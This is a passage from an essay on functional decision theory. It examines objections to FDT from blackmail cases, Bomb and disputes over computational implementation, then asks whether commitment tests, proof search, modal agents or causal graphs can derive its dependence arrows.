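so it is enough if refusing raises the chance by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the predictor breeds termites and puts them in the houses of exactly those people who she predicts won't pay. She can send everyone the same letter, word for word, and it will be true. An FDT agent who knows this pays, because paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000.

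Readers of the original story have to infer that the termites are independent of the agent's function. They infer it because the predictor only "learns" whether the rumour is true, and because they know how houses get termites. The termites being there before the agent chooses doesn't establish independence, since the predictor in Newcomb's problem also fills the box before the agent chooses, and functional decision theory still treats the contents as dependent on the agent's function.

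### "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table"

In his main objection to FDT's advice about blackmail, which doesn't concern any of these arrows, Schwarz asks why it should matter that someone who refuses to pay would probably not have received a threat. "You are being blackmailed," he writes. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent could end up in this position, and that the victim knows she'll never be in a similar situation again, so she can't be refusing in order to deter anyone.

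FDT's defenders reply by evaluating the agent's policy instead of the act alone. With the mechanical blackmail figures and an error rate of 0.09%, a million people who would pay lose a billion dollars in total. Among a million people who would refuse, 900 get the letter by mistake and together lose $900 million. Someone who had to choose her response before knowing whether a letter would come should therefore choose to refuse. But Schwarz's victim is one of the 900, each of whom would save $999,000 by paying.

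A commenter on Schwarz's post quotes a reply to him by a LessWrong user called dxu, who argued that the victim might be only a hypothetical version of herself that the blackmailer is considering, since the story never says why she has received the threat. If she refuses, dxu argued, she very probably is hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. This seems right for his story, unless the blackmailer predicts by running a conscious simulation, which Schwarz doesn't specify.

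Schwarz accepts that an engineer building a selfish agent for a world full of blackmailers might want one that refuses to pay. Schwarz would get the same protection by building a CDT agent with a sense of pride, who would rather see both herself and the blackmailer harmed than submit. Refusing is then the best choice given her preferences, even after she has received the letter. But this changes what she wants, and the original problem was about someone who only wants to keep her money.

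He also says that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He could accept every arrow in the FDT agent's graph and the error rate, and still say that she should pay. The stipulations about the blackmailer make refusing the better policy before any letter has come, but no detail about the blackmailer can settle whether that is a reason to refuse afterwards.

### What the simulation saw

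MacAskill makes a similar objection with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her choice and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulated agent took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect anyone's later behaviour.

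MacAskill says FDT recommends taking Left, and so burning to death to save $100. He thinks this breaks a principle that any decision theory should respect, which is that someone who is certain of each option's outcome should take the best one. Demski compared this objection to that of a gambler who loses a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in his favour and then calls the bet foolish. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2021 LessWrong post, similarly points out that people who take Left virtually never find a bomb there.

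These replies accept that FDT recommends Left, but a commenter under MacAskill's article noticed that the story doesn't settle whether it does. In the story, the predictor ran a simulation of the agent, but we aren't told what the simulated agent saw. The agent's graph needs one node for her output when she sees a bomb in Left and another for her output when she sees none. Which node has an arrow to the prediction depends on what the simulated agent saw.

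Suppose the simulated agent saw no bomb. She would take Left, which is free and safe, so the predictor would not put a bomb there. If the real agent sees a bomb anyway, the predictor has made its one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. The prediction does not depend on what the agent does when she sees a bomb, so FDT recommends paying the $100, as CDT and EDT do.

Now suppose the simulated agent did see a bomb. The agent's output on seeing a bomb then determines the prediction, and the calculation resembles the one for blackmail. If staying alive is worth *V* dollars to her, taking Left costs 10<sup>−24</sup> × *V* dollars on average, and taking Right costs almost exactly 100 dollars. FDT recommends Left unless *V* is above 10<sup>26</sup>. MacAskill's objection applies only to this version. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, retells the story and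 specifies that the predictor, called Omega, predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in the Left box.

Demski's rule that a problem must say how agents come to face it would have exposed the gap. The two blackmail stories don't have that gap. In both, the blackmailer predicts what the agent would do upon receiving the letter, so the arrow has to start from the node for receiving the letter.

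Even with the gap closed, the commenter thought that one form of MacAskill's objection succeeds against UDT, and presumably against FDT. An agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cares only about herself, she can reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is the simulation, which will end anyway, but that taking Left will kill her if she is real. So she should take Right. UDT can't represent this selfishness because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and doesn't mark which person in them is "me". Another commenter replied that even a selfish agent would want to commit herself to Left before opening her eyes. The first answered that she hadn't done so, which is Schwarz's point about the letter.

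## Is there a fact about which processes run the agent's algorithm?

In Bomb, the predictor works by simulating the agent. The agent and the simulation compute the same function, so the arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction looks as well justified as any in this literature. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that even this arrow is arbitrary, because there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm.

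FDT's defenders usually take for granted that there are facts about which processes run the agent's algorithm. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) bases its case for logical nodes on the line "Let us assume that both calculators correctly implement multiplication." This assumption leaves open what makes a physical device implement multiplication.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

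MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land. They are identical, except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If someone enters 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336.

If people in the foreign land read the minus sign as we do, their calculator works out the sum and reports its negative, so the two machines run different algorithms. But if a minus sign there means that the number is positive, and its absence means that it is negative, then both machines add and differ only in notation. Nothing inside either calculator determines which description is right. MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes, and that a process runs a particular algorithm only relative to some interpretation of its inputs and outputs.

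MacAskill then applies this to Newcomb's problem. The predictor's simulation ends in some physical state, such as a figure on a screen. On one reading of that state, the simulation ran the agent's algorithm, so under FDT the agent should take one box, but on another it ran a different algorithm, so the agent should take both. MacAskill thinks the choice of reading is arbitrary, and that FDT therefore gives no definite advice.

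Simple electronics has the same ambiguity. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a system that one can read as computing either AND or OR, depending on what uses its output. A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high would be an example:

| Inputs | Output | If high means "true" | If high means "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | true AND true = true | false OR false = false |
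| high, low | low | true AND false = false | false OR true = true |
| low, low | low | false AND false = false | true OR true = true |

MacAskill is right that nobody can say what such devices compute without interpreting them, but FDT's advice may not change with the interpretation. Suppose the foreign calculator does report the negative of the sum. If the sum were 7000, it would show −7000, so its display still depends on the sum. Now suppose the predictor's screen shows "2" whenever the simulated agent takes one box, and the predictor, who knows this, fills box B when she sees a "2". This could be described as the agent's algorithm in an odd notation, or as a different algorithm that always returns the opposite. Under either description, the output of the agent's function determines whether the box is full, so the agent should take one box.

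The minus sign is therefore a bigger problem for the definition of subjunctive dependence, which requires two systems to compute the same function, than for the arrow itself. Barnett's reconstruction avoids the problem because it lets an event depend on the agent's output if the event follows logically from that output. MacAskill expects the same problem for accounts that use similar algorithms, or that let one algorithm depend on a different one, but he doesn't work this out. His other argument is a bigger problem for a looser definition, because it concerns processes that nobody would want to connect to the agent.

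### Rocks and economies

MacAskill thinks the best response to his objection would be a good account of when two physical processes perform the same computation. But most accounts rely on a mapping from physical states to computational states, and many mappings are possible, which means that many processes count as running many algorithms at once. If the process underlying some part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm, an agent who imagined the algorithm giving a different output would have to imagine a different economy too.

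This could easily outweigh everything else in her calculation. In an economy worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, a change of one part in ten million is worth more than the $979,000 difference between the options in Newcomb's problem. An agent who cared about the country's wealth would have to choose her boxes by guessing which choice was better for the economy.

The worry comes from the philosophy of mind. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes its two best-known versions. Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary open system realizes every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves among a finite list of states by fixed rules. John Searle claimed that for any program and any sufficiently complex object, there is some description of the object under which it runs the program. Putnam took his result to show that running the right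 program can't be what gives something a mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses his argument against machine consciousness, and lists rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy among the things that would have to be conscious if running the right program were enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the problem with a rock warming in the morning sun. Its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If someone labels the first and third temperatures "0" and the second and fourth "1", the rock has gone through the sequence 0101, like a device that keeps switching between two states. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains how Putnam extends this to any ordinary object and any finite automaton. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so someone can label its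 state at each minute with whichever automaton state is required at that point.

Chalmers objects that these labels fit only what actually happened. An object runs an automaton only if it would move from a state labelled A to a state labelled B however it had reached the first state. The rock fails this test, because if it were at temperature T in the evening, it would cool down. The object must also be disposed to make the transitions that never come up. A calculator used only once, for 6288 + 1048, counts as an adding machine only if it would have shown 4 for 2 + 2.

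Chalmers shows that some very simple objects meet these conditions for every automaton that takes no input. The object needs only a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states (a clock) and a part that stays wherever one sets it (a dial). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he therefore also requires the object to have separate physical parts corresponding to the parts of the computation.

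With that addition, Chalmers's reply deals with most of the problem about the economy. FDT's function takes a probability distribution, a graph and an observation. An economy would need parts that represented each of these, and it would have to produce the right act for every possible input, whereas Putnam's rock only has to pass through a suitable sequence of states once. An economy is very unlikely to do this by accident. If part of the economy does it because the traders there follow FDT, then the agent should imagine that part changing too, and the effect of that change is relevant, contrary to what MacAskill supposes.

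The reply still needs some limit on which mappings count. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds that if any mapping is allowed, every neural network implements every algorithm under minimal conditions, even on a causal account of implementation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a stricter proposal by Anderson and Piccinini (2024), which requires that knowing the exact physical state reveal no more about the rest of the computation than knowing only the computational state. The rock fails this test because its temperature reveals whether it is at the first "0" or the second. FDT's defenders could adopt a condition like this.

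However, when two readings both meet Chalmers's conditions, the conditions give no way to choose between them. The foreign calculator would show the sum with its sign reversed whatever keys someone pressed, so it qualifies both as a machine that adds and as one that negates sums. Shagrir argues in *Minds and Machines* that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow a single system to implement several different complex automata at once.

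Chalmers's conditionals are about possible situations, such as someone pressing different keys, and they can establish that a calculator adds. FDT also needs conditionals about impossible situations, such as what the calculator would show if 6288 + 1048 were 7000. Someone who is sure that two calculators both add still has to decide whether both displays would change with the sum. It is sensible to decide that they would, but this doesn't follow from a theory of implementation, which only identifies the processes an arrow might connect.

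### Ten voters

Even if philosophers agreed about which processes compute which functions, the modeller would still have to decide which function to use. Each node in equation (4) corresponds to one exact set of inputs, so someone who remembers a different breakfast has a different node. An exact copy in an identical room would share the agent's node, but hardly anyone else would.

Yudkowsky and Soares need a more generous standard for what counts as running the agent's algorithm in the election example in their conclusion. An agent can pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and she receives $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine other agents all vote. If all ten know that everyone follows CDT, none of them votes unless they are already convinced that the others will. FDT agents vote, because each realizes that the others will "reason symmetrically".

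The ten agents presumably have different memories, and so different inputs. If each has her own node, and no arrows connect the nodes, then setting one agent's output leaves the other nine as they were. Let *v* be the probability that each of the others votes, independently of the rest. Voting is then worth

$$1{,}000{,}000\,v^9 - 1{,}000$$

dollars, which is positive only if *v* is above about 46%. An FDT agent who expects the others to stay at home will stay at home too, just as a CDT agent would.

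Now suppose the modeller links *k* of the nine to the agent, so that they vote if she does. She should vote if *v*<sup>9−*k*</sup> is above 0.001:

| Voters linked to the agent | She should vote if each remaining voter's chance of voting is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.1% |
| 9 | (she votes regardless) |

The gym example needs the same kind of link between an agent and her later self. Yudkowsky and Soares justify it by saying there are "no relevant differences" between her present and later decisions. Suppose getting fit takes 36 trips. If she treats all 36 decisions as linked, always going is worth $1,000,000 and always skipping is worth $36,000. If today's decision is independent of the others, and one missed trip won't affect her fitness, she gains $1,000 by skipping.

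No two days are exactly alike. It may be raining today, and if rain is a relevant difference, she can skip the gym and still expect to go next week. Next week she may be tired. A modeller who counts every such difference as relevant would let her skip the gym every time, while one who counts none would have her go even with a fever, because staying in bed would mean that she never gets fit.

We can't define a relevant difference as one that changes what the function returns, because two calculations can have the same answer without being connected. For example, 6288 + 1048 and 7000 + 336 both equal 7336, but it isn't obvious that if one of them were 7000, the other would be too. Similarly, two people may both vote, but for unrelated reasons.

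Yudkowsky and Soares draw this line in different places in the same paper. In the smoking lesion problem, a difference in taste is enough to give two versions of the agent separate, unlinked nodes. In the election, ten people's decisions all change together even though their beliefs differ. Both choices are reasonable, since a taste for smoking is relevant to whether to smoke, while a memory of breakfast isn't relevant to whether to vote. But equation (4) treats both kinds of difference the same way, so the modeller has to distinguish them.

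### The part of the agent that decides

Soares sent the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that discuss what has to be the same in two processes. Carlsmith had written an essay on whether people can control the past. His main example is a deterministic AI system and its perfect copy, in identical rooms far apart. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too, and Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy for either to take the $1,000.

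He then makes the copies less alike, by giving them hats of different colors or letting the copying process introduce small errors. They might then write different things on their whiteboards, but he thinks it very plausible that their choices about the money would remain strongly correlated, and that each should take this into account. He is less sure about a copy that sees a light showing that the other has already chosen. The light, unlike a hat, may change how the copy thinks about its decision.

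Soares replied that two agents need to share only a decision algorithm to cooperate, which is much smaller than a whole mind. He imagined that he and Carlsmith were playing a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can safely catch a hare alone. Each would recognize the game, do the same short calculation and reach the same answer. If they instead each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing identical pictures, their pictures wouldn't match, because the drawings would depend on personal details they don't share. Soares would say that the common calculation governs both players in the stag hunt, and that neither player controls the other. Carlsmith found this description coherent, but suspected that the disagreement would soon be about words.

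One can put Soares's idea in terms of equation (4) by splitting the function into two steps. The agent first reduces her whole situation to a simple problem, and then solves that problem. If *h* is the reduction and *g* is the solution,

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = g(h(P, G, x))$$

Two voters with different beliefs may reduce their situations to the same problem, which leaves out irrelevant details such as what each ate for breakfast. A single node for *g*'s answer to that problem then determines what both voters do.

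This is a good answer to the problem of the ten voters, but the function alone doesn't determine where to split it. A function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, and there are many ways to break one into steps. If *h* leaves its input unchanged, every voter has her own node. If *h* sorts situations by the act they lead to, everyone who votes shares a node, whatever their reasons. To justify a split between these extremes, the modeller has to look at how the voters' brains actually reach their decisions, which again raises the question of what a physical process computes.

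Experiments can answer part of that question. For example, someone can change the colour of a voter's hat to see whether it affects her decision. Soares also allows that personal traits affect some people's choices more than others'. He says that someone still wavering over Newcomb's problem has a messy decision procedure, sensitive to her personality and to whatever arguments she has just heard, whereas he has settled on a theory and applies it. If that's right, the decisions of ten convinced decision theorists may be strongly linked, while ten ordinary citizens might each use a different procedure.

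### Dependence as a matter of opinion

In his comments on MacAskill's article, Demski agreed that the indeterminacy was a big challenge for FDT, but suggested that dependences might not need to be objective. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and already accept a lot of freedom in choosing which probabilities represent a problem. Demski thought that people could treat logical counterfactuals as subjective in the same way, instead of as facts they must uncover before they can know what FDT recommends. He conceded that more indeterminacy is still worse, and that already having plenty of freedom to get things wrong is no reason to happily accept more.

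The concession matters because evidence constrains probabilities in a way that it doesn't constrain arrows. Two people who disagree about a coin's bias will come to agree if they toss it often enough, but they can't settle a disagreement about an arrow this way, because the function always returns the same output for the same input.

Subjective dependences would also undermine the main argument for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents do better than others in fair problems when their beliefs are accurate. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem draws no arrow from her function to the prediction. She applies equation (4) correctly and takes both boxes. The predictor has modelled her well and left box B empty, so she gets $1,000, as she expected. If dependences are subjective, her model contains no mistake, and she is an FDT agent who does no better than a CDT agent. FDT's defenders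 can say that she went wrong only if there is a fact about whether the arrow belongs in her model.

Demski said he was happy for FDT to need facts about which algorithms a process runs, partly because he thinks he needs them anyway. In his view, whether an organism is suffering depends on what computations are occurring in it, so anyone with a computational theory of mind has the same problem. He also agreed with MacAskill that a successful account shouldn't have very many processes running very many algorithms at once, and said this requirement was one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

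FDT's defenders therefore share this difficulty with many philosophers of mind, though Putnam treated it as a reason to give up the computational theory of mind. FDT also requires more than a theory of suffering does. Knowing which computation is occurring in an organism's brain might be enough to decide whether it suffers, but to decide whether an agent should pay $1,000 to vote, FDT's defenders must also know whether nine other people's computations are similar enough to hers that they would all change together.

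## Has anyone found a procedure that works out the dependences?

In the cases so far, a person has had to judge every dependence, including whether nine other voters would change their minds along with the agent. A procedure would instead start from a description that doesn't mention dependences, such as a list of causes and effects or the text of some computer programs, and produce the arrows that represent them. Of the few procedures proposed, those that use causal facts miss a dependence that FDT's defenders want to include, and those that use proofs work only when the agent can read a program that describes the whole world.

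### Binding oneself beforehand

Nozick challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky answered in *Timeless Decision Theory* by testing whether the variable in question would change if the agent irrevocably bound herself to an act in advance. If she binds herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, the predictor will foresee it and fill box B, so even a CDT agent would bind herself.

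His version of the lesion is a gene that makes people likely to chew gum and likely to die of throat abscesses. Gum itself gives some protection:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Binding herself to avoid gum wouldn't remove the gene, and would raise her risk of dying whether or not she has the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison for the original smoking lesion case, citing Burgess (2004).

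The test can be written as a rule. Let *X* be some feature of the problem, and let bind(*a*) mean that the agent binds herself to act *a* early enough. Draw an arrow from her decision to *X* if and only if, for some acts *a* and *b*,

$$P(X \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{bind}(a))) \neq P(X \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{bind}(b)))$$

This test uses only ordinary causal modelling. An experimenter could even estimate the probabilities by randomly binding some people to one-box and others to two-box, then looking in the boxes. The test therefore derives the arrow to the prediction and correctly omits the one to the lesion. It also gives no arrow to the agent's nationality or her termites.

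Yudkowsky's "Newcomb's Soda" shows that the test does more than separate old causes from new ones. A subject will drink one of two sodas, assigned by a pseudo-random algorithm. One gives her an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. People who drank the chocolate soda later receive $1,000,000, and people who eat vanilla ice cream receive $1,000. In past trials, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. The subject could bind herself before the soda is assigned, but this wouldn't affect the assignment, so she should eat vanilla. Even an EDT agent would bind herself to vanilla, because such an early commitment isn't evidence about the soda.

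Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four chose vanilla, though one first said chocolate. Four friends are too few to show what most people think, but some people find it natural to take one box and choose vanilla.

Binding can affect a prediction in ways that deciding can't. Suppose a predictor only reads a public register of pledges. Signing the register changes the prediction, so the test finds a dependence, but an agent who hasn't signed can't change the prediction by deciding in front of the boxes. Yudkowsky would exclude this case, because he applies his argument only where an act brings the agent the same outcome whenever she decides on it. But to know that Newcomb's problem meets this condition, one must already know that the predictor tracks late decisions as well as early ones. He admits that his argument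 "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement", since CDT's defenders will say that someone who decides late receives the million without having caused it. Schwarz agrees that binding oneself before the prediction is right, but notes that it turns one's future self into an automaton.

The test also fails for the psychological twins, whose decisions Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate to be causally independent. Once the twins are apart, an agent who binds herself to cooperate does not affect her twin, so there is no arrow and she does better to bind herself to defect. If her twin is a copy, it would have inherited any commitment she made before the copying. But FDT's defenders want a dependence even between twins with no shared past. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory. If the species live on different sides of the universe,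 no commitment by one can affect the other, however early it is made.

### Choosing the source code

A test posted on LessWrong in January 2020 moves the commitment back to when someone writes the agent's program. A prediction then depends on the agent to the extent that it uses correlations that would hold whichever program the designer chose. Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people one-box, 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and a predictor looks only at eye colour. A designer can break the correlation by giving a brown-eyed agent a program that two-boxes, so the prediction doesn't depend on the agent.

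If the predictor has watched the agent in earlier Newcomb problems, whichever program the designer picks will also have produced that earlier behaviour, so the correlation survives and the agent should take one box. This reasoning supplies the link to past choices that someone had to add by hand in MacAskill's version of the case. In the smoking lesion case, writing a program that refrains from smoking doesn't change the agent's arteries, so the correlation breaks and the agent smokes.

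This test's answers also come from causal facts, since writing a program is an ordinary cause. Its proponent concluded that FDT is just CDT applied to the choice of source code. That doesn't quite match equation (4), because a designer replaces the agent's function, as in the variant FDT′ that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected. If someone destroyed every agent that runs FDT, for example, a designer would write a different program, but an agent already running FDT couldn't save herself by returning a different act.

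One reader objected that FDT should apply to humans, who don't control their source code. The reply was that people can adopt new habits and ways of thinking. Someone would then have to decide which habits count as part of the program. If a lesion is in the circuits that weigh reasons, a new habit might change those circuits, and the test has no result until someone decides whether they belong to the program or to the lesion. Another reader pointed out that an agent who chooses her own code must use earlier code to do it, which some still earlier code must have chosen.

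The test treats twins much as the first one did. It counts their decisions as linked if one designer installs the same program in both, but not if two designers on different sides of the universe happen to write the same program.

### Searching for proofs

Proof-based versions of UDT can connect programs that have no causal link. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), imagined an agent with access to its own source code and a string of memories and sensory data, which must choose an output. In the simplest proof-based version, the world is also a program that the agent can read. Write *A*() for the agent's output and *U*() for the payoff that the world program returns. For each action *a*, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form

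$$A() = a \;\rightarrow\; U() = u$$

and then takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the world program runs the agent's code twice, once to determine whether box B is filled and once for her actual choice. She can prove that one-boxing gives 1,000,000 dollars and two-boxing gives 1,000, so she takes one box. The dependence follows from the program's text, so nobody has to draw it as an arrow in a graph. The predictor could use different code, as long as the agent can prove that it always returns the same output as hers. Twins on different sides of the universe cooperate for the same reason.

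For the smoking lesion, a simple world program calculates the agent's chance *c* of dying of cancer without running her code. She can prove that smoking is worth 1,000,000(1 − *c*) + 1,000 dollars and that refraining is worth 1,000 dollars less, so she smokes.

This procedure does derive the dependences, including the one between isolated twins that the causal tests missed. But a programmer had to write the world program, including the line that runs the agent's code inside the predictor. The programmer left that code out of the part about arteries based on the same judgement that led Yudkowsky and Soares to leave out the arrow. Avoiding that judgement would require a world program detailed enough to describe a real predictor's brain, and an agent able to prove things about that program.

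### The five-and-ten problem

Even with a complete description of a very simple world, the proofs can mislead the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains how with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take $5 or $10, and the payoff is whatever she takes. Her program searches for a proof of "if *A*() = 5 then *U*() = *x*, and if *A*() = 10 then *U*() = *y*". If it finds one where *x* is greater than *y*, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. Now consider the sentence

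$$P:\quad \big(A() = 5 \rightarrow U() = 5\big)\ \text{and}\ \big(A() = 10 \rightarrow U() = 0\big)$$

Suppose *P* had a proof that the program could find:

1. The program would find the proof and, since 5 is greater than 0, return 5.
2. The world would pay $5, making the first half of *P* true.
3. The program would not return 10. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of *P* would be true as well.
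4. *P* would therefore be true.

The agent's proof system can reproduce this reasoning about her own program, so it proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*". By Löb's theorem, any system of the relevant kind that proves this about a sentence also proves the sentence. So *P* is provable, and if her search is long enough to find the proof, she takes the $5. Her logic contains no error, but the claim that taking the $10 would pay nothing is true only because she doesn't take it, and she doesn't take it because she has proved that claim.

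*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious counterfactual. Cutting the search short doesn't reliably prevent it, because spurious proofs can be short too. A little uncertainty doesn't prevent it either, because an agent who is 95% sure that she faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. She also can't count on experience to correct her, since she never takes the $10 and so never sees the result.

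*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a remedy in which the agent is willing to defy proofs about her own action. Her program first looks for a proof that it won't return 10. If it finds one, it returns 10. Otherwise, it does the same for 5. Suppose again that *P* had a proof. The world program pays $10 for returning 10, so *P* would imply that the agent doesn't return 10. Her program would find this proof and return 10, which would make *P* false. The system can no longer show that *P* would be true if it were provable, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails.

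This works because the agent can't prove in advance which action she won't take. It solves the five-and-ten problem if she searches for proofs long enough, but it doesn't help when she can't find a proof of what an action would yield, which is normal for anyone facing a human predictor.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid the problem. An FDT agent would benefit from consistent beliefs about herself, but she would still need a rule for working out what would follow from an act she won't take.

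### Modal agents

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In a tradition called program equilibrium, players submit programs that can read each other's source code. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an Alignment Forum post from July 2026, gives a short history. In Tennenholtz's work from 2004, cooperation at first required the programs to be identical. Barasz and colleagues removed that requirement in 2014 with "modal agents", programs whose rules refer to what is provable about the other player. (The post adds that none of the researchers in this tradition follows FDT, but Yudkowsky is one of Barasz's co-authors.)

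One such program cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. If two of these programs play each other and it is provable that both cooperate, each will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. Because this implication can itself be proved, Löb's theorem implies that mutual cooperation is provable, so both programs cooperate.

The same idea works for Newcomb's problem. Let the predictor fill box B if and only if she can prove that the agent will one-box, and let the agent one-box if and only if she can prove that box B is full. Writing □ for "it is provable that",

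$$\text{full} \leftrightarrow \square(\text{one-box}) \qquad\qquad \text{one-box} \leftrightarrow \square(\text{full})$$

By the same reasoning, the box is full and the agent takes only that box. The two programs have different code, and only proof connects them.

But the agent never compares her options, because her designer chose the rule for her. In the smoking lesion problem, the corresponding rule would be to refrain if and only if she can prove that she won't get cancer. She can't prove that, so she smokes, which is the verdict FDT's defenders want. If she could prove it, she would give up smoking and gain nothing by it. These agents show that a connection between programs can be derived from their code, but using it to choose an action would require another procedure.

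### Probabilities in place of proofs

Logical induction, which researchers at MIRI introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent could use it to estimate the probability of each payoff given each output of her own program.

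In Newcomb's problem, an agent using logical induction could learn that one-boxing is correlated with payoffs of a million, and take one box. In the smoking lesion problem, it would likewise count smoking as bad news if outputs of "smoke" had been correlated with cancer. It would then need something like the tickle defence, as an EDT agent does. Logical induction replaces the missing proofs, but its conditional probabilities don't show whether a correlation comes from a predictor or a lesion.

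They also become unreliable when the agent is nearly sure what she'll do, because she has few cases of the alternative to learn from. She could gather more by sometimes acting at random. But if the predictor can't foresee those random acts, the contents of box B won't vary with them, and she will learn that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. If the predictor can foresee them, she will learn that one-boxing pays more. The design of the randomness therefore affects which dependence she finds.

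### Graphs with a node for the decision rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, return to graphs. They give each variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision *D* is her decision rule, written *D̃*. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from her decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction. An FDT agent picks the rule that maximizes

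$$\mathbb{E}\left[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde{D} = \tilde{d})\right]$$

They classify six theories in this way, including three whose agents choose a rule without first updating on what they observe:

| Theory | How the agent evaluates a rule | Where she gets the information | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on it physically | Randomized experiments | One-box | Defect |
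| Updateless EDT | Conditions on it | Observation | One-box | Cooperate |
| FDT | Intervenes on it "logically" | No known method | One-box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT and FDT use the same expression but give different answers about the twins because they use different graphs. Intervening on the agent's policy could mean changing what her source code compiles into only on her own machine, which leaves her twin unchanged, or changing it everywhere, which changes her twin too. The modeller has to say which is meant before drawing the graph.

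MacDermott and colleagues explain that one can obtain the graph for updateless CDT by randomly assigning decision rules to agents in the same situation and recording what happens. In Newcomb's problem, the rules must be assigned before the predictor examines the agents. This is the advance-commitment test run as an experiment, and it has the same limitation with twins. For FDT, they say there is "an epistemic problem" because nobody can yet explain how an agent could, even in principle, find out the effects of a logical intervention. FDT's graphs therefore still have to be supplied as inputs.

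The framework does rule out some graphs. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the agent decides to one-box if and only if the million is missing. A predictor who fills the box for one-boxers then can't be right. An arrow from the act to the prediction would create a loop, because the prediction affects what the agent sees, which affects her act. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by making accurate predictions depend on the agent's rule instead of her act. This helps in writing a consistent story, but it doesn't help choose between the two graphs of the twins.

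They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in questionable cases such as the smoking lesion. They don't model that case, but if people with the lesion are more likely to have a rule that prescribes smoking, conditioning on that rule raises the probability of cancer, and an updateless EDT agent refrains. In that case, accepting the substitute means giving up the combination of one-boxing and smoking. Under updateless CDT, randomly assigned rules wouldn't correlate with the lesion, so the agent would smoke.

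MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) quotes a correspondent who thought that FDT's real contribution might be supplying the graph. The correspondent thought that people go wrong because they can't formalize problems with very good predictors, and that game theorists would get the right answer once someone specified the problem fully. This is plausible for Newcomb's problem with a simulator, but less helpful for the twins, where the two graphs specify the problem equally fully and give opposite answers.

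### Proposals from 2026

Sjölander proposes a "personal decision theory", in which an agent maximizes her own counterfactual utility according to her subjective model. Sjölander claims that, under certain assumptions, this theory is optimal by a measure that compares what would happen if a whole population were made to follow different decision theories. The paper uses the smoking lesion as its running example and ends with a formal analysis of Newcomb's problem. But it relies on structural equations that already contain the dependences, so someone has to supply them.

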